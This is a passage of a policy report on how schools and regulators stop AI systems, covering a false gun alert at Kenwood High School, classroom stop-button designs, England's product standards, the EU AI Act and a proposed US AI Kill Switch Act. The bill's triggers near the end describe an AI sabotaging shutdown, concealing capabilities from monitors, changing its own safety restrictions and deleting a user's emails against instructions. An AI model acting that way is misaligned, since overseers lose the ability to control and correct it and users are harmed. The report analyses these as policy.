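The district bought the system, Omnilert, in 2023 and had it running in every school by the spring of 2024. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the county police, explains the procedure. When the software finds an object that resembles a firearm, it sends an alert to trained staff in the district's safety department. They either validate the alert and call the police or cancel it, in which case nobody should do anything more. Principals and some other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only for their information.

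The times below come from the statement, except for the time of dispatch, which comes from a lawsuit that Allen and three other pupils filed a year later, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*.

- **7:04 pm:** Omnilert sent the alert.
- **7:05 to 7:06 pm:** The district's head of school safety, one of its safety managers and a county police officer who works with schools reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
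- **7:17 pm:** Kenwood's principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after school hours, the officer called the local police station.
- **7:21 pm:** The police sent officers to the school.
- **7:23 pm:** The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

The principal had not seen the cancellation. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, describes the findings of an investigation by Maryland's Inspector General for Education. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The cancellation came as a separate text, which the inspector general says someone zooming in on a phone screen could easily overlook. The principal reported noticing it only after trying to reach the safety staff and then hearing from the police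 that they had cleared the grounds.

The pupils' lawyer gives a different account in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, saying that the principal overrode the alert's cancellation and asking whether a principal had the authority to do so. No court has ruled on the claim. The district needs a better way to deliver cancellations if the principal missed the message, or a rule about who may reopen a cancelled alert if the principal saw it and disagreed.

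Omnilert says that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". That would be dangerous as an absolute rule, because reviewers with two minutes and one image will sometimes cancel an alert about a real gun. A principal who doubts a cancellation should be able to challenge it by going to the people who made it. The district now tells administrators to take concerns directly to its senior safety or schools staff. That would have helped at Kenwood only if somebody had answered, since the principal had already tried to contact the safety staff.

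### Why the cancellation did not travel as far as the alert

According to the inspector general, five people from the school system and ten from the police department received the Kenwood alert. Omnilert says that all fifteen were also told it had been cancelled. So some people in the police department knew the alert was false, including one who had helped to cancel it, but the department still sent officers. The station that sent them was acting on a phone call from a colleague, and cancelling the alert in Omnilert had no effect on that call.

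Stopping an AI system does not recall an alert that someone has already passed on. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the inspector general warned that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved. A stop therefore has to reach everyone acting on the system's output, including people who heard of it second-hand.

The officers at the scene were the last people who could have prevented the harm. According to the lawsuit, they had the picture of Allen with the crisps but did not look at it before drawing their guns, and they handcuffed and searched all four pupils. Allen later started therapy, and he avoids the benches where the police found him.

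The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts. If each recipient independently has a 5% chance of missing a cancellation, the chance that at least one misses it is 54% with 15 recipients and 23% with five. But if the gun is real, a shorter list leaves fewer people who can lock doors or move pupils to safety.

Changing when people receive the alert might achieve more. According to the lawsuit, Omnilert's monitoring team approves each image first, and the district had set the system to notify administrators and police at that point, before district staff had reviewed the image. If principals were alerted only after the district's review, Kenwood's principal would not have received the image, but in a real shooting principals would get the alert about two minutes later.

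The inspector general also advised staff to use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. This addresses the cause more directly than training, if the app marks the image itself as cancelled. The district responded mostly with retraining and reminders. It had told investigators that administrators received in-person training before the system went live, but it supplied no attendance logs, so the inspector general could not confirm this.

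Alerts are cancelled so often that even rare failures to pass on a cancellation matter. The district has received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police. The pupils' lawyer says there are 12 false alarms a day across the county, which would mean 2,160 cancellations in a 180-day school year. If one in a thousand cancellations didn't reach someone, and that person called the police, armed officers would respond to a harmless pupil about twice a year.

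### Should the district have switched the system off?

The cancellation applied to one alert, and the detection system stayed in use. Omnilert and school officials said the system had worked as intended. The company believes it should alert people to anything that could be a firearm, because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. A county councillor who had asked for a review said the district and the police had shown him cases in which the system helped prevent harm, but the joint statement gives no details.

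The company blamed the false alarm on the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image, but the inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand and had not detected the bag as a threat. Allen, who saw the image when police showed it to him, said it looked like a bag of chips. Without an agreed cause, the district could not show that it had removed the fault, although it could still make the response to a false alarm safer.

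Allen and the other three pupils are Black, and his family believes that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software analyses a moving object and does not consider race or gender. That reasoning does not rule out bias, because a system that ignores race can still raise more false alarms about some groups than others. Comparing false alarm rates between groups would test for this, but it would not show whether the principal would have reported a group of white pupils, as Allen's grandfather asks.

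On 17 November 2026, nearly 13 months after the incident, the four pupils sued. *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, 2026) lists Omnilert, the district and its staff, the police department and individual officers as defendants. The pupils want damages and an order barring the district from using the system until it improves its training and procedures.

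The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails* urges American states to prohibit or strictly limit AI systems in schools that label objects as weapons. It also recommends contracts that let a district leave after a material failure or a civil rights concern. Baltimore County's contract with Omnilert is worth $2.6 million and runs until 2027. A district that can't leave its contract early may have to keep paying for a system it has suspended, which gives it a reason to keep the system running.

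### A chatbot that closed with its supplier

The Los Angeles school district had to stop using a chatbot because the company behind it was failing. The district launched the assistant, called "Ed", in March 2024 to answer questions from pupils and parents on topics such as grades and attendance. That June, its supplier, a start-up called AllHere, furloughed most of its staff. The district switched the chatbot off less than three months after launch.

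Schools lost the chatbot at the end of the school year, when it was still too new for many people to depend on it. Families could still look up much of the same information on the website behind it. Losing the chatbot mid-term after two years of daily use would have been far more disruptive, especially if schools had stopped answering routine questions by phone.

Pupils' data was the more lasting problem. A former AllHere engineer alleged that the chatbot shared pupils' personal information with other companies that did not need it and sent requests through servers abroad. The Federation of American Scientists states as fact that the supplier misused student data. Switching off the chatbot prevented any further sharing, but it could not retrieve any information that other companies already held.

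The memo recommends that contracts limit what data a supplier collects, set deadlines for deleting it and require the supplier to certify the deletion when the contract ends. It also recommends data portability, so that a district can take its records elsewhere. These terms are useful when a district leaves a solvent supplier, but a supplier that has run out of money may have nobody left to delete the files or certify the deletion. Regular deletion during the contract gives better protection because it leaves less data to recover if the company collapses.

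### A stop timed for an exam

In China, several AI companies restricted their products during the national university entrance exam, the *gaokao*, which ran from 7 to 10 June 2025. The dates were known in advance, and more than 13 million candidates had registered. A candidate with a hidden phone could otherwise have photographed a question and received an answer in seconds.

Press reports at the time said that Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi switched off photo recognition during exam hours, while Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao kept the feature but declined to answer questions about exam papers.

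A planned stop avoids most of the delays of an emergency stop. Nobody has to detect anything or decide under pressure, and the companies can test the restriction the week before. Restoring the feature is also simple, because it was never faulty.

Exam candidates made up about 1% of China's population, so nearly everyone who lost photo recognition on Yuanbao or Kimi was a legitimate user, such as a university student with coursework to finish. Refusing only exam questions avoids disrupting most of these people, but the software must be able to recognise an exam question, and it can also block a younger pupil's homework that looks similar. Companies could not disable the feature only for candidates unless they knew who was sitting the exam, much as Anthropic could not exclude only foreign users in June 2026.

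Neither approach blocked every way to cheat with AI. A candidate could still type out a question, which is slower and harder to hide, or get help from someone running an open model on their own computer. Exam halls also ban phones and search for them, so if cheating fell, it would be unclear how much the AI companies had contributed. The suspension is better understood as an extra barrier, worth having because it lasted only a few hours a day.

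### Losing a chatbot in the middle of a lesson

On Tuesday 10 June 2025, the last day of China's university entrance exam, ChatGPT had a fault that affected users worldwide for more than ten hours, including most of the British school day. No one had ordered this stop, and teachers who had planned lessons around the chatbot had no warning.

During the outage, some requests failed while others went through. If a third of requests fail and each pupil needs ten replies to finish an exercise, a pupil has less than a 2% chance of getting all ten at the first attempt, and in a class of 28, probably nobody will. Some pupils will still be making progress, which tempts the teacher to wait, but moving the whole class to another activity after the first few failures would waste less of the lesson.

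An outage like this could be a natural experiment in losing an AI tool, but only if schools knew which lessons had relied on it and what the pupils did instead. Studying it would also underestimate the work that follows a safety stop, because an outage gives teachers no reason to doubt the tool's earlier answers. If an AI tutor has given dangerous advice, the teacher must also find out which pupils read it.

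### A thin record

These four cases (a false alert, a failing supplier, an exam and a technical fault) are too different to support any estimate of how often schools need to stop AI or how quickly they do it. None of them involved a teacher stopping a tutor that was giving pupils harmful replies. Only the Kenwood case has times to the minute, but the joint statement ends with the first officer's arrival and does not include when the police released the pupils, so the total stop latency is unknown.

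Accounts of Kenwood also differ on basic facts. In the week of the incident, Tsui and Sottile reported in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* that police had handcuffed and searched one student, whereas the lawsuit says four. The district reported over 7,000 cameras, while the inspector general counted 9,500. Most of what is known about the principal's actions comes from the principal's account to investigators and a complaint by the opposing side's lawyers.

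There is no incident register specifically for schools. The AI Incident Database, which covers all kinds of AI, links the Kenwood case to three reports on its *Taki Allen* page. It draws heavily on the press, so cases involving armed police or a large contract are more likely to appear in it. When a teacher sees a bad answer, closes the chatbot and carries on with the lesson, the incident will probably go unrecorded, although this may be the most common and most successful kind of stop.

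The Federation of American Scientists recommends continuous monitoring, public reporting and a structured response to incidents for AI in schools. To make stops comparable, each report would need to include the timing of each step, from the start of the harmful behaviour to the end of its effects, and identify anyone who had not heard about the stop. At Kenwood, the fact that some people had not heard mattered more than the two minutes it took to cancel the alert.

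## What should a stop in a classroom do?

A factory's emergency stop serves trained adults who work with the same machine every day. A classroom has one adult and about thirty children, and the adult may be a substitute teacher who has never used the software.

### Designing for one adult and thirty children

Suppose a teacher walks round 30 pupils and spends ten seconds at each screen. A full round takes five minutes, so if nobody put a hand up, a dangerous reply would be on display for an average of two and a half minutes before the teacher saw it. A monitor or the pupils will therefore have to raise most alarms.

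Pupils often share laptops, so a stop should act on the pupil's account. If it locks the laptop instead, the next pupil to open it can't work, while the first can carry on at another machine. More seriously, if a pupil types while logged in as whoever used the laptop last, an alert about self-harm will send an adult to the wrong child. Alerts should therefore give the device and the room as well as the name on the account.

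On a weak network, the teacher's tablet may lose its connection while the pupils' laptops keep theirs, so a stop command from the tablet won't reach the laptops. The teacher can still stop the session without a network by telling everyone to close their lids. This takes about ten seconds and a substitute can do it without a password, but the AI tutor will still be available when a pupil opens the laptop at home.

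Pupils should be able to pause only their own chats, because some will press a stop button for fun. If each of 30 pupils has a 1% chance of stopping the AI for the whole class during a lesson, about one lesson in four will lose time to a prank. Access for adults can be much less restricted, because a needless stop wastes only a few minutes. A card on the teacher's desk could carry a code that stops the AI for the whole class but can't restart it. A pupil who copies the code could interrupt a lesson but couldn't undo a real stop, and the school can change the code every week.

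The school doesn't control the supplier's servers. It can block the tutor's web address on its own network, but pupils can still use it at home. Suspending the pupils' accounts works anywhere, if the school manages them.

### What England asks of AI products

The main official guidance for suppliers in England is the Department for Education's *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards last updated on 19 January 2026. The department expects an AI tutor to block harmful text and images throughout a conversation, including when words are misspelled or in another language. Its filter should suit the pupil's age and needs, and work on any device where the pupil signs in with a school account.

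The product should also keep a log of prompts and replies. When it blocks something, it should explain why in language the pupil can understand. It should alert staff if a pupil looks for harmful material or reveals something that suggests a safeguarding problem. Each school has a designated safeguarding lead, who is responsible for protecting pupils from harm. Suppliers should confirm the lead's contact details before anyone uses the product, and send the most serious alerts to the lead "within an agreed timescale", which the department doesn't set.

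The January update added sections on mental health, manipulation, and pupils' cognitive, emotional and social development. A product should detect signs of distress such as mentions of suicide, a sudden rise in requests for help, and heavy use at night. It should respond in tiers, from suggesting support pages to alerting the safeguarding lead, and always direct the pupil to human help. Davies (2026) suspects in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* that many tools in schools don't yet meet the new expectations.

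The department asks for "sufficient" testing with a realistic range of users, repeated before each new version is released, but it sets no pass mark.

The standards do include one kind of stop. An AI tutor should have a time limit that pupils cannot bypass. When a pupil reaches it, the tutor ends the session and stays blocked until a teacher or administrator resets it. Teachers can override the limit if they record a reason.

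A compliant tutor must therefore be able to end a session, lock the pupil out and wait for an adult, but the only required trigger is a time limit. The department doesn't ask for a control that lets a teacher stop a tutor that gives dangerous answers, or for a way to stop the tutor for a whole class. It also doesn't limit how long a stop may take or ask suppliers to test that stops work. A teacher who finds a fault can use the formal complaints process that every supplier should have, but filing a complaint doesn't stop the tutor from replying to pupils.

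Software for managing pupils' devices may fill part of this gap. Apple says its Classroom app lets teachers lock pupils' iPad screens, and GoGuardian says its classroom software has a similar control. A screen lock is a useful second stop because it doesn't depend on the tutor's supplier. However, it hides the chat without ending it, and it locks the pupil out of everything else on the device, including any digital textbook that could have replaced the tutor.

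The department has a chance to add a teacher's stop. On 10 November 2026 it set out plans for a certification scheme that will cover AI tutoring tools among other products, according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026). *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the department will run the scheme itself and may legally require companies to take part if too few join. If the certificate covers only what is in the current standards, an AI tutor could earn it without giving the teacher a stop button.

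The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* offers a smaller opportunity. It invites visual examples for an online guide to the standards that the university is developing with the department. An example of a teacher stopping a faulty AI tutor would at least show suppliers what is missing.

### An American proposal for suspending a tool

The Federation of American Scientists, in its memo to American states, recommends that each school district have a rapid response plan for serious harm, such as a data breach, an unsafe output or errors that affect many pupils. The district would first contain the problem, suspending the system if necessary. It would then tell the affected families and the state education department within a fixed time, such as 48 to 72 hours. It would also work with the supplier to find the cause, and publish a summary of what it will change.

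The memo advises districts to err on the side of intervening when pupils' safety is at risk. That matches the threshold rule, because a school can usually replace a tutor with a textbook with little disruption. But the memo is only a proposal and doesn't settle who at a school may order the suspension.

England's standards mostly cover the first seconds of an incident, when a filter blocks a reply and an alert goes out, while the American plan covers the days that follow. Neither covers the minutes in between, when a teacher has to get thirty pupils off a faulty AI tutor and back to work.

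### Four systems, four kinds of stop

#### Tutors

Staff should be able to stop an AI tutor separately for a pupil, a class or a school, and the supplier should be able to stop it for every school that uses it. Stopping it across a school makes sense once a second class has the same problem. When the supplier stops it everywhere, which only the supplier can do, it should tell schools at once. Otherwise, their staff may spend the lesson looking for a fault in their own network.

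A wider stop must also override a narrower restart. If the school has suspended the tutor, a class teacher who presses "resume" should see that the school's stop is still in force.

#### Automated marking

Grades that a marking tool has already issued remain in place when the tool is stopped. Suppose an update on Tuesday makes a tool mark essays too harshly, and a teacher notices on Friday. By then, the tool has graded 90 of a year group's 120 essays, and some of the grades are in pupils' reports. The stop should prevent the tool from grading the other 30, label the 90 grades as provisional wherever they appear, and prevent other software from using them to place pupils in sets. Deleting the grades would be worse, because a pupil may need one for an application that closes that afternoon. Staff can re-mark the urgent essays first.

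Checking a sample isn't a quick way to clear the remaining grades. If a teacher re-marks 20 of the 90 at random and finds no errors, up to 11 of the other 70 could still be wrong, using a 95% upper bound.

A hold is much less disruptive if a teacher has also marked the work. England's Joint Council for Qualifications lets teachers use chatbots to help mark coursework, but never as the sole or primary marker, according to Head Topics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots for Marking*. A teacher who breaks that rule by merely approving the tool's marks has no human judgement to use during a hold and has to start again. The problem could soon extend well beyond one school, since over 60% of awarding organisations in a survey described in FE News' *Digital Assessment* called AI-assisted marking a priority.

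Staff also need records of the original marks. England's filtering and monitoring standards apply only to products that pupils use, so they don't require logs from a marking tool that only teachers use. Teachmate (2026), which makes AI software for teachers, says it logs outputs anyway and keeps the logs for 28 days. If a parent challenged a September grade in December, those logs would be gone. For as long as a pupil can appeal a mark, the school should keep a record of the tool's version, the mark it gave and any change the teacher made.

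Those changes could also trigger a hold. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that grading systems report how often teachers override them. If the override rate jumped from 5% to 20% in a week, that would be a good reason for a hold.

#### Exam supervision

Some exam software monitors candidates through a webcam and flags possible cheating. If it fails, the exam should carry on. In a hall, a human invigilator can take over. A candidate at home has no invigilator, so the software should save the answers and stop the clock while an exams officer arranges for someone to watch by video. If nobody is available, the candidate could finish unsupervised and answer questions about the work afterwards.

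A flag should not end anyone's exam either. If the software wrongly flags 1% of honest candidates, a sitting of 100 honest candidates has a 63% chance of at least one false flag. An honest candidate whose screen locks 70 minutes into a two-hour paper can't recover that attempt. Waiting does little harm, because staff can review a recording the next day and cancel a dishonest candidate's result.

#### Cameras and alarms

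The principal of Kenwood High School reported missing the cancellation of a false gun alert, and armed police came. A cancellation should go to everyone who received the alert, change the image they already have open, and prompt each of them to confirm. Anyone who hasn't confirmed within a minute should get a phone call. In the earlier example with 15 recipients, calls that reach 95% of those who missed the message would cut the chance that anyone remains unaware of the cancellation from 54% to below 4%.

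Staff who phone the police about an alert should log the call immediately, so that whoever cancels the alert knows to phone the police directly.

### When a pupil is disclosing self-harm

Suppose a pupil tells the tutor that she has been hurting herself, and the tutor stops. A filter may have classed her message as harmful content, or she may have reached the time limit. The teacher may have stopped the tutor for the whole class because of someone else's chat, or the supplier may have withdrawn the model. The pupil can't tell which of these happened, only that the conversation ended after she disclosed something painful.

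The time limit is a particular risk because it can lock out a pupil who badly needs help. The Department for Education lists repeated refusal to end a session as a sign of distress, so such a pupil may be among the most likely to reach the limit. The department doesn't specify which rule should take priority.

The simplest response is to end the chat at once. A school could also show a fixed message, alert a named adult or preserve a record of the conversation, and each has a weakness if used alone:

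| Response | What it achieves | What goes wrong if it is the only response |
|---|---|---|
| End the chat at once | A faulty tutor can't give harmful advice | The pupil may feel punished, and no adult knows |
| Show a fixed message | The pupil sees wording that specialists approved beforehand | The message can't respond to what she writes next |
| Alert a named adult | Somebody can go to her | The adult may be away, and she doesn't know anyone is coming |
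| Preserve a record | She doesn't have to repeat everything | Nobody may read it in time |

The school should use all three additions together. Only the alert brings a person to the pupil, so it should get the most testing. *DfE updates AI safety expectations for schools* (Education Business, 2026) reports that Bridget Phillipson, education secretary when the department updated its standards, said the standards would make sure pupils were directed to human support when they needed it. A tutor that only displayed an error would not direct pupils to that support.

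If the tutor is working properly and has only reached its time limit, it is reasonable to let the chat continue until the adult arrives. The pupil is already talking, a supportive reply might keep her there, and the time limit can wait another ten minutes. But if the tutor may be faulty, its next reply could do serious harm, so the fixed message should replace it immediately.

Most of what is known about sudden withdrawal comes from adults who use companion chatbots. When the company behind one of these, Replika, removed erotic role-play in February 2023, many users said their companion's personality had changed, and some described their reaction as grief. They had chosen a product designed for attachment, whereas the department tells suppliers not to give school tutors a personality or let them build relationships with pupils. A pupil should therefore be less attached to a tutor, but those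 adults' experience is a good reason to explain a stop rather than let the chat vanish.

The message should not sound like a reprimand. "We blocked your message because it contained harmful content" would sound like one, even if it were accurate. A helpline number is little use to a child without a phone, and schools in England are now phone-free during the day by default, according to Mondaq's *KCSIE 2026* (2026). The message should also promise only what staff can deliver, unlike the one in the stranded taxi in Wuhan.

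Classmates may see the screen, and an adult who hurries to one desk will attract attention. The pupil's screen should look almost the same as it does during an ordinary pause, and the adult can ask her to help with something outside the room. The class teacher needs to know that the pupil should stay in sight, but doesn't need to read what the pupil wrote. The department already wants suppliers to give only authorised staff access to this kind of information.

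Most alerts will be false because real disclosures are rare. Suppose 1,000 pupils each use the tutor twice a week for 38 weeks, and 20 of those 76,000 sessions include a real disclosure. A detector that catches 90% of disclosures and wrongly flags 0.5% of other sessions will raise 18 correct alerts and about 380 false ones, many of them perhaps from pupils writing about *Romeo and Juliet*. If each false alert takes ten minutes to check, the school will spend about 63 hours a year on them. The checks are worth it if missing a disclosure is more than about 21 times as bad as an unnecessary ten-minute conversation, which it plainly is. But ten false alerts a week could still make staff slower to respond to a real one, so the supplier should keep trying to reduce them.

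### A specification for a tutor in a class of thirty

The following example specification is for a 50-minute lesson with a teacher who has a tablet and thirty 12-year-olds who each have a school laptop. The times are starting points for a school to adjust after trying them out.

| Trigger | What stops | Who can order it | Who can restart it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pupil wants a break or dislikes a reply | That pupil's chat | The pupil | The pupil |
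| The filter blocks a dangerous reply | That pupil's chat | Automatic | The class teacher, after reading the reply |
| The monitor detects a possible disclosure | That pupil's chat, which changes to the fixed message | Automatic | The safeguarding lead |
| An adult sees a dangerous reply, or the filter blocks replies to three pupils within ten minutes | The whole class | Any adult in the room, or automatic | The class teacher, once staff know the cause |
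| Two classes stop on the same day, or safeguarding alerts fail | The whole school | The head, the safeguarding lead or the IT manager, acting alone | Any two of them together |
| The supplier finds a fault that affects several schools | Every affected school | The supplier | Each school, after the supplier clears the fault |

The rule about three pupils should cause few needless stops. If the filter wrongly blocks one reply in 500 and the class receives 90 replies in ten minutes, about one ten-minute period in 1,200 will have three or more wrong blocks. A chemistry lesson about bleach would cause needless stops more often, because the wrong blocks would come in clusters.

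For a class stop, each step has its own limit:

| Step | Limit | How the class meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 60 seconds after the dangerous reply appears | A monitor checks every reply, and pupils have a "tell my teacher" button |
| Decide | 15 seconds | The adult doesn't have to give a reason |
| Command | 5 seconds | One button on the tablet, or the code on the desk card |
| Propagate | 10 seconds | The order goes to all 30 accounts at once |
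| Confirm | 10 seconds | The tablet shows how many of the 30 chats have paused |
| Settle | 20 seconds | Half-written replies disappear and pupils look up |

The total is two minutes. If each pupil gets ten replies per lesson, the class receives six a minute, so up to 12 replies could appear in that time. If the tablet shows only 29 chats paused, the teacher walks to the remaining pupil and closes their laptop. After the stop, the teacher asks whoever saw the dangerous reply what they read and whether they have done anything with it.

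A disclosure has different time limits. The fixed message appears within five seconds, and the alert goes to the safeguarding lead at the same time. If the lead hasn't acknowledged it after two minutes, it goes to a deputy and the school office. Somebody must be with the pupil within ten minutes. If the lead and the deputy are each available 80% of the time and their absences are independent, at least one is available 96% of the time. The alert also goes to the office because both could be away together, for example at the same training course.

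The screen for an ordinary pause reads: "The tutor has paused. You haven't done anything wrong, and your work is saved. Please look at your teacher." After a disclosure, the last sentence changes to: "Ms Patel knows and will come to talk to you. If you need someone sooner, tell any adult." The software names a staff member only after that person has acknowledged the alert. Until then, the screen shows a message that the school is finding someone to talk to the student.

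The fallback is a paper worksheet on the same topic, which the teacher puts out before the lesson starts. The department already expects a tutor to suggest offline activities when a pupil reaches the time limit, so a supplier could provide worksheets for stops too. Some pupils need more than paper. A partially sighted pupil who relies on the tutor to read text aloud loses access to the lesson when it stops, so the school needs a separate read-aloud program that keeps working.

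The tutor pauses by default when the network is unreliable. The teacher's tablet sends the tutor's server a signal every 20 seconds, and the server pauses the class if it receives none for 60 seconds. If an accidental pause happens once every 20 lessons and lasts five minutes, the class loses 0.5% of its lesson time. The laptops store the pause message so they can display it without a connection. An offline laptop can't send an alert, so its screen must never show a message that an adult knows. The message should tell the pupil to speak to someone in the room.

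If a pupil sends a disclosure just as the connection fails, the laptop keeps the message hidden and encrypted so the next user can't read it. When the connection returns, the laptop sends the message to the safeguarding lead, not the tutor.

The log records the time of each step, who ordered the stop, the model version and which pupils saw the reply. The teacher can see everything except disclosures. No entry expires while the school is investigating, even if the normal retention period has ended.

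Before a restart, someone tests the stop button and the safeguarding alert. Pupils then start new chats, because an old conversation might lead the tutor to repeat the dangerous answer. For the first lesson, the tutor offers only quizzes, and open-ended chat returns the next day if nothing has gone wrong.

Other ages would need different rules. An article from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, argues that AI for young children should have strong guardrails that loosen as they grow up. Six-year-olds, for example, shouldn't restart their own chats, and a picture of a teacher would help them more than three sentences.

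### A trial before term

A school can't tell from a supplier's paperwork whether any of this works. The EDDS Institute, drawing on its audits of ten educational technology platforms, told a parliamentary committee that documents don't show whether systems operate safely in practice. It called for independent audits and for checks on the controls themselves. A school can do a modest version on a staff training day, using its own laptops and network:

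| What staff do | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Stop all 30 laptops in the middle of a task, 20 times | Every chat pauses within 10 seconds of the order, every time |
| Give the desk card to five adults who have never used the tutor | Each one stops the class within 30 seconds without help |
| Disconnect the teacher's tablet, then the whole network | The class pauses within 60 seconds, and no offline screen claims that an adult knows |
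| Stage ten disclosures, some at lunchtime and some while the safeguarding lead is out | An adult reaches the "pupil" within ten minutes in all ten |
| Invite volunteers from an older year to interfere with one another's chats for 15 minutes | Nobody stops or restarts another person's chat |
| Switch a practice lesson to the fallback without warning | Everyone is working again within three minutes, including anyone who needs text read aloud |
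| Sign in from outside the school during a school-wide stop | The tutor refuses every account |
| Try to restart a class while the safeguarding alert is broken | The tutor stays paused until the alert works |

Adults should play the pupils in the staged disclosures, because acting out self-harm could distress a child. Everyone who might receive the alert should know that drills happen, though not when.

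After 10 successful disclosure drills, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, and after 20 successful class stops, 14%. Repeating the drills through the year would lower those figures, as long as the supplier doesn't change the system between drills.

Schools in England could conveniently run a stop trial when they review their filtering and monitoring, because the same people would already be checking the same devices for the same kind of risk. Since September 2026, according to Mondaq, a senior member of staff has had to carry out this review at least once a year, with support from the safeguarding lead and IT staff, and keep records of the checks. The department has also added advice on AI to its filtering and monitoring standards. Schools should consider whether they need a system that can handle AI-generated content in real time, according to the advice quoted in *The 2026 DfE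 Filtering and Monitoring Standards*, a page from Smoothwall, which sells such software.

A school that fails one test can still use the tutor with limits. If the class stop is slow, pupils can use quizzes without open-ended chat until the supplier fixes the stop. If an adult doesn't reach the "pupil" in time, the school should keep chat off until it has named more people to receive the alert and repeated the drill.

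## What does the law require, and who may order a stop?

Following the specification above is voluntary for schools. From December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will require a stop control in some of the systems that schools use. As of late November 2026, no American federal law requires one. Several bills are pending in Congress, California's governor has published proposals, and the British government has rejected such a requirement.

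### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its most detailed duties for systems it classes as "high-risk". It divides those duties between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. For an automated marking tool, the software company is the provider and the school is the deployer.

Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider to enable the person overseeing the system to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". This is close to a safe stop, although the Act does not define a safe state. The duty applies only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue that its product needs no button.

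Suppose a school in Dublin used the marking tool that began grading essays too harshly after an update. Once the duties apply, several people could stop it:

1. **The teacher who oversees the tool** presses the button. Article 26(2) requires the school to choose someone with the necessary competence, training and authority, so this person should not need permission.
2. **The school** suspends the tool under Article 26(5) if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may put pupils' health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. It must also tell the provider and the national authority without undue delay.
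3. **The provider** acts under Article 20 if it has reason to think the tool breaches the Act. It must immediately correct the tool, withdraw it from the market, disable it or recall it.
4. **The national authority** can investigate and order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the tool. It sets the deadline, which can be no longer than 15 working days. If the provider does nothing, the authority can restrict or ban the tool itself.

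The school does not have to wait for the provider to agree that anything is wrong.

The Act gives the European Commission a separate power over general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. This is the closest European equivalent to the shutdown powers being debated in the United States, but the process involves evaluation and dialogue and could take far longer than an emergency allows.

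### Which school systems are high-risk?

The Act lists four educational uses: deciding who gets a place, evaluating what pupils have learned, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and watching for cheating in tests. Applied to the systems in this report, the list gives these results:

| System | High-risk under the education list? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Marking tool | Usually | It evaluates learning |
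| Exam supervision software | Yes | It looks for cheating |
| Tutor that tests pupils and chooses their next lesson | Yes | It evaluates learning in order to steer it |
| Tutor that only answers questions | Probably not | It does none of the four |
| Email agent in the school office | No | It does none of the four |
| Camera that looks for guns | No | It does not monitor tests |

Article 6 also exempts some systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, as long as they do not profile people. Software that sorts essays by class before a teacher marks them might qualify.

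The list is about decisions that shape a pupil's education. A tutor that explains how to make a toxic gas might therefore not need a stop, even though a tool that misgrades an essay would. A school buying a tutor should ask for a stop button in the contract instead of assuming the Act guarantees one.

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the table and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machines. A system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply.

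The Act leaves the engineering to technical standards. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. A provider that follows a standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Act, but only once the standard is finished and the EU has published a reference to it. Such a standard could make the "stop" button testable by setting a time limit and describing the safe state for each kind of system.

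### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. The details below come from the text that Lieu's office posted, which is dated 13 July.

The bill covers AI systems developed using computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. A company would have to comply if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would update these definitions within 90 days and then every year. Unless CISA changed the revenue test, a young company could release a very capable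 model and remain exempt until the year after its revenue from the model reached $500 million.

Each covered company would need the technical ability to stop the model producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. CISA would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as throttling, disabling one capability, or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version.

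The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, could order a stop after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that at least one of these incidents had occurred outside structured testing:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
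- It behaved in a way its developer or operator did not intend, and caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions. The bill calls this a "loss-of-control scenario".

The last trigger sets no minimum level of harm, so it might apply to an agent that ran on a covered model and deleted a user's emails against instructions. The order would still have to be proportionate to the incident.

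A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to challenge the order in a federal appeals court. The request for reconsideration would not suspend the order, and it would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days.

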